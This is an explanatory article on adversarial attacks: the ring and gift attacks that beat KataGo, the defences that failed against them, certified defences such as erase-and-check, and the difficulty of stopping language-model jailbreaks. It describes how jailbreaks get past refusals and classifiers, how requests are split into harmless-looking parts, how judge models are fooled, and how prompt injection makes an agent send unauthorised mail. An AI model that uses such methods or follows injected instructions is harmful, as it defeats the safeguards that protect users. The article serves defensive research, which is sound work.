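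The adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, so its strength against ordinary opponents did not predict its result against this one. Wang and colleagues had chosen Go partly because they expected it to be hard to attack, since self-play already trains a program against an opponent that is trying to win.

The same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against them. Human players transferred the strategy much more successfully. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and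 Sai.

The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author reports that the program often stops misjudging a position when someone edits it to break the ring but keeps its other important features. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The activity was similar up to a late layer, where a few channels diverged sharply.

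### Defences that stop only known attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a later network with this training, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, still by capturing a ring.

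In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further, along with two others. By their definitions of robustness, a program should avoid game-losing blunders that a human would not make, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. Training an adversary that beats it should also take a lot of computation. These definitions do not use distance.

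The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutions, which work on small neighbourhoods, might cause mistakes about large groups of stones.

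| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
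| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attacks except the gift attack capture a ring. Human players find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but a defence learned against one often failed against the next. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. It then needs to recapture one, but the rules forbid the move because it would repeat an earlier position, so the opponent rescues a group that was already lost. This attack took only 6% of the computation used to train the network it defeated.

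The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program, but training it for longer did not raise its win rate above 4% at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo increased its search to 65,536 visits. More search therefore protected KataGo against some adversaries, although others still won often.

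The transformer result makes convolutions an unlikely cause of the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never try the strategies that would expose its mistakes. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the success rate of a ring attack, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust but still vulnerable.

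Training against a larger variety of attacks might eventually work, since defending against any fixed attack took little computation. But in the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

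In August 2026, Ke Jie, a former world champion, said that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing confused-looking moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones (ifeng, 2026). His claim, made in a livestream, did not come from a controlled test, but it matches the earlier nine-stone result. The programs are much harder to beat with ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (Kang, 2026, in the Korean *Electronic Times*), but he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026).

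### Certificates for reinforcement learning

KataGo is an example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Certificates exist for such programs, but they cover a different threat. They usually assume that an attacker, or a faulty sensor, changes each observation by a small amount:

the program receives sₜ + δₜ instead of the true observation sₜ, with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step t

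The certificate is a lower limit on the total reward over a whole run. *CROP* (2021) obtains one by adding random noise to the observations and bounding how fast the average total reward can change. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, an average reward of J, rewards between J_min and J_max, and a run of H steps, the guaranteed average is at least about:

J − 0.4 × (J_max − J_min) × ε√H / σ

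The factor √H appears because H changes of length ε can add up to a combined length of ε√H. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 100, the average reward with noise is 80, σ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01. Over 100 steps, the changes can lower the average by at most 8, so the guarantee is 72. Over 10,000 steps, the possible loss is 80, so the guarantee falls to 0, the lowest possible reward.

This calculation applies to changes fixed before the run begins. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an attacker's change at one step may depend on earlier observations and actions, which makes the effect of the noise harder to analyse than for a single image. *CROP* also certifies percentiles of the reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends the approach to objectives that give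 extra weight to bad outcomes. In its tests, training a program to be more risk-averse raised the certified limit up to a point, but lowered it beyond that.

Such certificates are useful for a robot with an imprecise camera. They would not have helped KataGo, which received the correct board position but misjudged it. Wang and colleagues make a related criticism of an attack that added two stones to the board as if KataGo had played them. They argue that anyone who could force KataGo to make particular moves could simply make it resign.

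### What a certificate for a language model would have to cover

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Many also use a separate classifier to screen prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer despite these safeguards.

A full guarantee would mean that no prompt produces a harmful answer. It would have to cover every wording and language, long conversations, and requests split into harmless-looking parts. The synonym lists and embedding boxes in the previous section cover only versions of a known sentence. The attacker here only needs to get a useful answer, and does not have to preserve a sentence or hide the attack from a human reader.

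Even a narrow part of this problem is too large to check case by case. If a vocabulary has 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, found a way to cover all of these additions with 21 checks. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe:

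1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Continue until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmful prompt P and adds a sequence α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P. If the filter recognises P as harmful, erase-and-check must flag P + α, whatever α contains. For any collection of harmful prompts, this means:

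share of altered prompts that erase-and-check flags ≥ share of original prompts that the filter flags

Developers can therefore calculate the certified detection rate without running an attack. With Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, as the filter, the rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 test prompts. A perfect score on 120 prompts is still consistent with a true detection rate of about 97.5%.

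The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add tokens. The method must try removing every block of up to d tokens if the attacker can insert one block anywhere, or every combination of up to d tokens if the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Growth in checks for n tokens | Checks for a 100-token input, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
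| In one block anywhere | nd | 1,811 |
| In k blocks anywhere | (nd)ᵏ | Depends on k |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

In the tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. The tests with Llama 2 went only as far as 12 tokens in a single block and three scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, so the guarantee against scattered tokens, which takes the longest to compute, may also be the least urgent.

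Extra checks can also increase false alarms, because one mistaken flag is enough to block a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently, with a probability of 0.1%, it would block about 2% of harmless prompts after 21 checks and 84% after 1,811. In practice, errors on similar versions are not independent, and training the filter on shortened prompts reduces false alarms. DistilBERT accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts when checking for a block of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 accepted 97% when checking for 20 tokens at the end, but did worse when checking for blocks.

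The certified detection rate is the same for every d. A larger d protects against longer additions but increases running time and false alarms. A filter that flags every prompt would have a certified detection rate of 100%, so the rate means little without the filter's accuracy on harmless prompts.

The guarantee covers only added tokens. When an attacker rewrites the request, the certificate applies to the new prompt only if the filter would flag that prompt or a version of it with some tokens removed. Kumar and colleagues list changes to the original words as future work.

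They also tested three faster versions that have no certificate. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with automatically generated endings, in under 0.03 seconds each. Another repeatedly removed the token whose removal most raised the filter's estimate of harm, and detected over 94% after nine steps.

Later certificates use random changes to the prompt, as in randomized smoothing. SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks, so a new type of attack could still violate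 the resulting guarantee.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify against changes to a limited number of tokens in one part of the prompt. In their tests on Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes another smoothing method, which works with any language model, including those with secret weights.

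### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier helped to break many image defences. All four argue that a decade of work has not solved the problem of small image perturbations, and that language models make security research harder in three ways.

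An attacker's goal is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers, because a misclassified image is easy to recognise but "harmful" has no formal definition. Image researchers could also use an ℓp ball as a rough limit on how much the attacker may change an image, because the right label depends on the original image. A bomb recipe is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so there is no natural limit on which prompts the attacker may use. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model.

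Automatic searches have more difficulty finding attacks in text than in images, because text consists of separate tokens that a program cannot adjust gradually, as it can a pixel. Human experts still find stronger attacks than these searches do. Defenders therefore cannot easily generate the worst cases for training or testing, and most defences respond to known attacks.

Researchers also struggle to evaluate the results. They often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge can be wrong, and attackers can fool it. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Companies update their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

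These difficulties do not apply equally to every attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Success can be easy to define, for example as the agent sending an unauthorised email, but the attacker can still word the instructions in unlimited ways.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to recognise a cat in some pictures and not in others. They reply that a model can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions.

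For scientific understanding, they still recommend narrow, formal problems that researchers can study rigorously, and they mention jailbreaks of limited length as a possible example. Erase-and-check solves a problem of this kind. Its proof shows that a guarantee is possible for a language-model filter, though only against an attacker with far less freedom than a real one.

### Measured protection

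Developers can instead try to make successful attacks rare and measure how often they still occur. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking language model and a defending one against each other. Four types of attack succeeded between 45% and 62% of the time against the original model, and between 7% and 25% of the time after training. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that defenders trained this way became steadily more robust to attacks held back from training, although attackers sometimes settled on a narrow range of strategies.

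This covers realistic attacks that no current certificate covers, though it offers no proof. Developers can also combine safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. Whether a low failure rate is enough depends on the harm from one failure and the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, so limiting repeated attempts would matter as much as the failure rate.

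Attackers have repeatedly got past the safeguards on deployed language models. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see little progress against the strongest attackers. They warn that rare failures become more serious as models become more capable, and they object to keeping defences secret because outside researchers then cannot test them properly.

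A measured win rate can become outdated. In the Go experiments, an adversary that had stopped winning began winning again after further training. Tseng and colleagues report how much computation a new successful attack requires, which is more informative than a win rate against old attackers. This measure is harder to apply to language models, because the best attacks often come from people, whose effort can't be measured in GPU-days.
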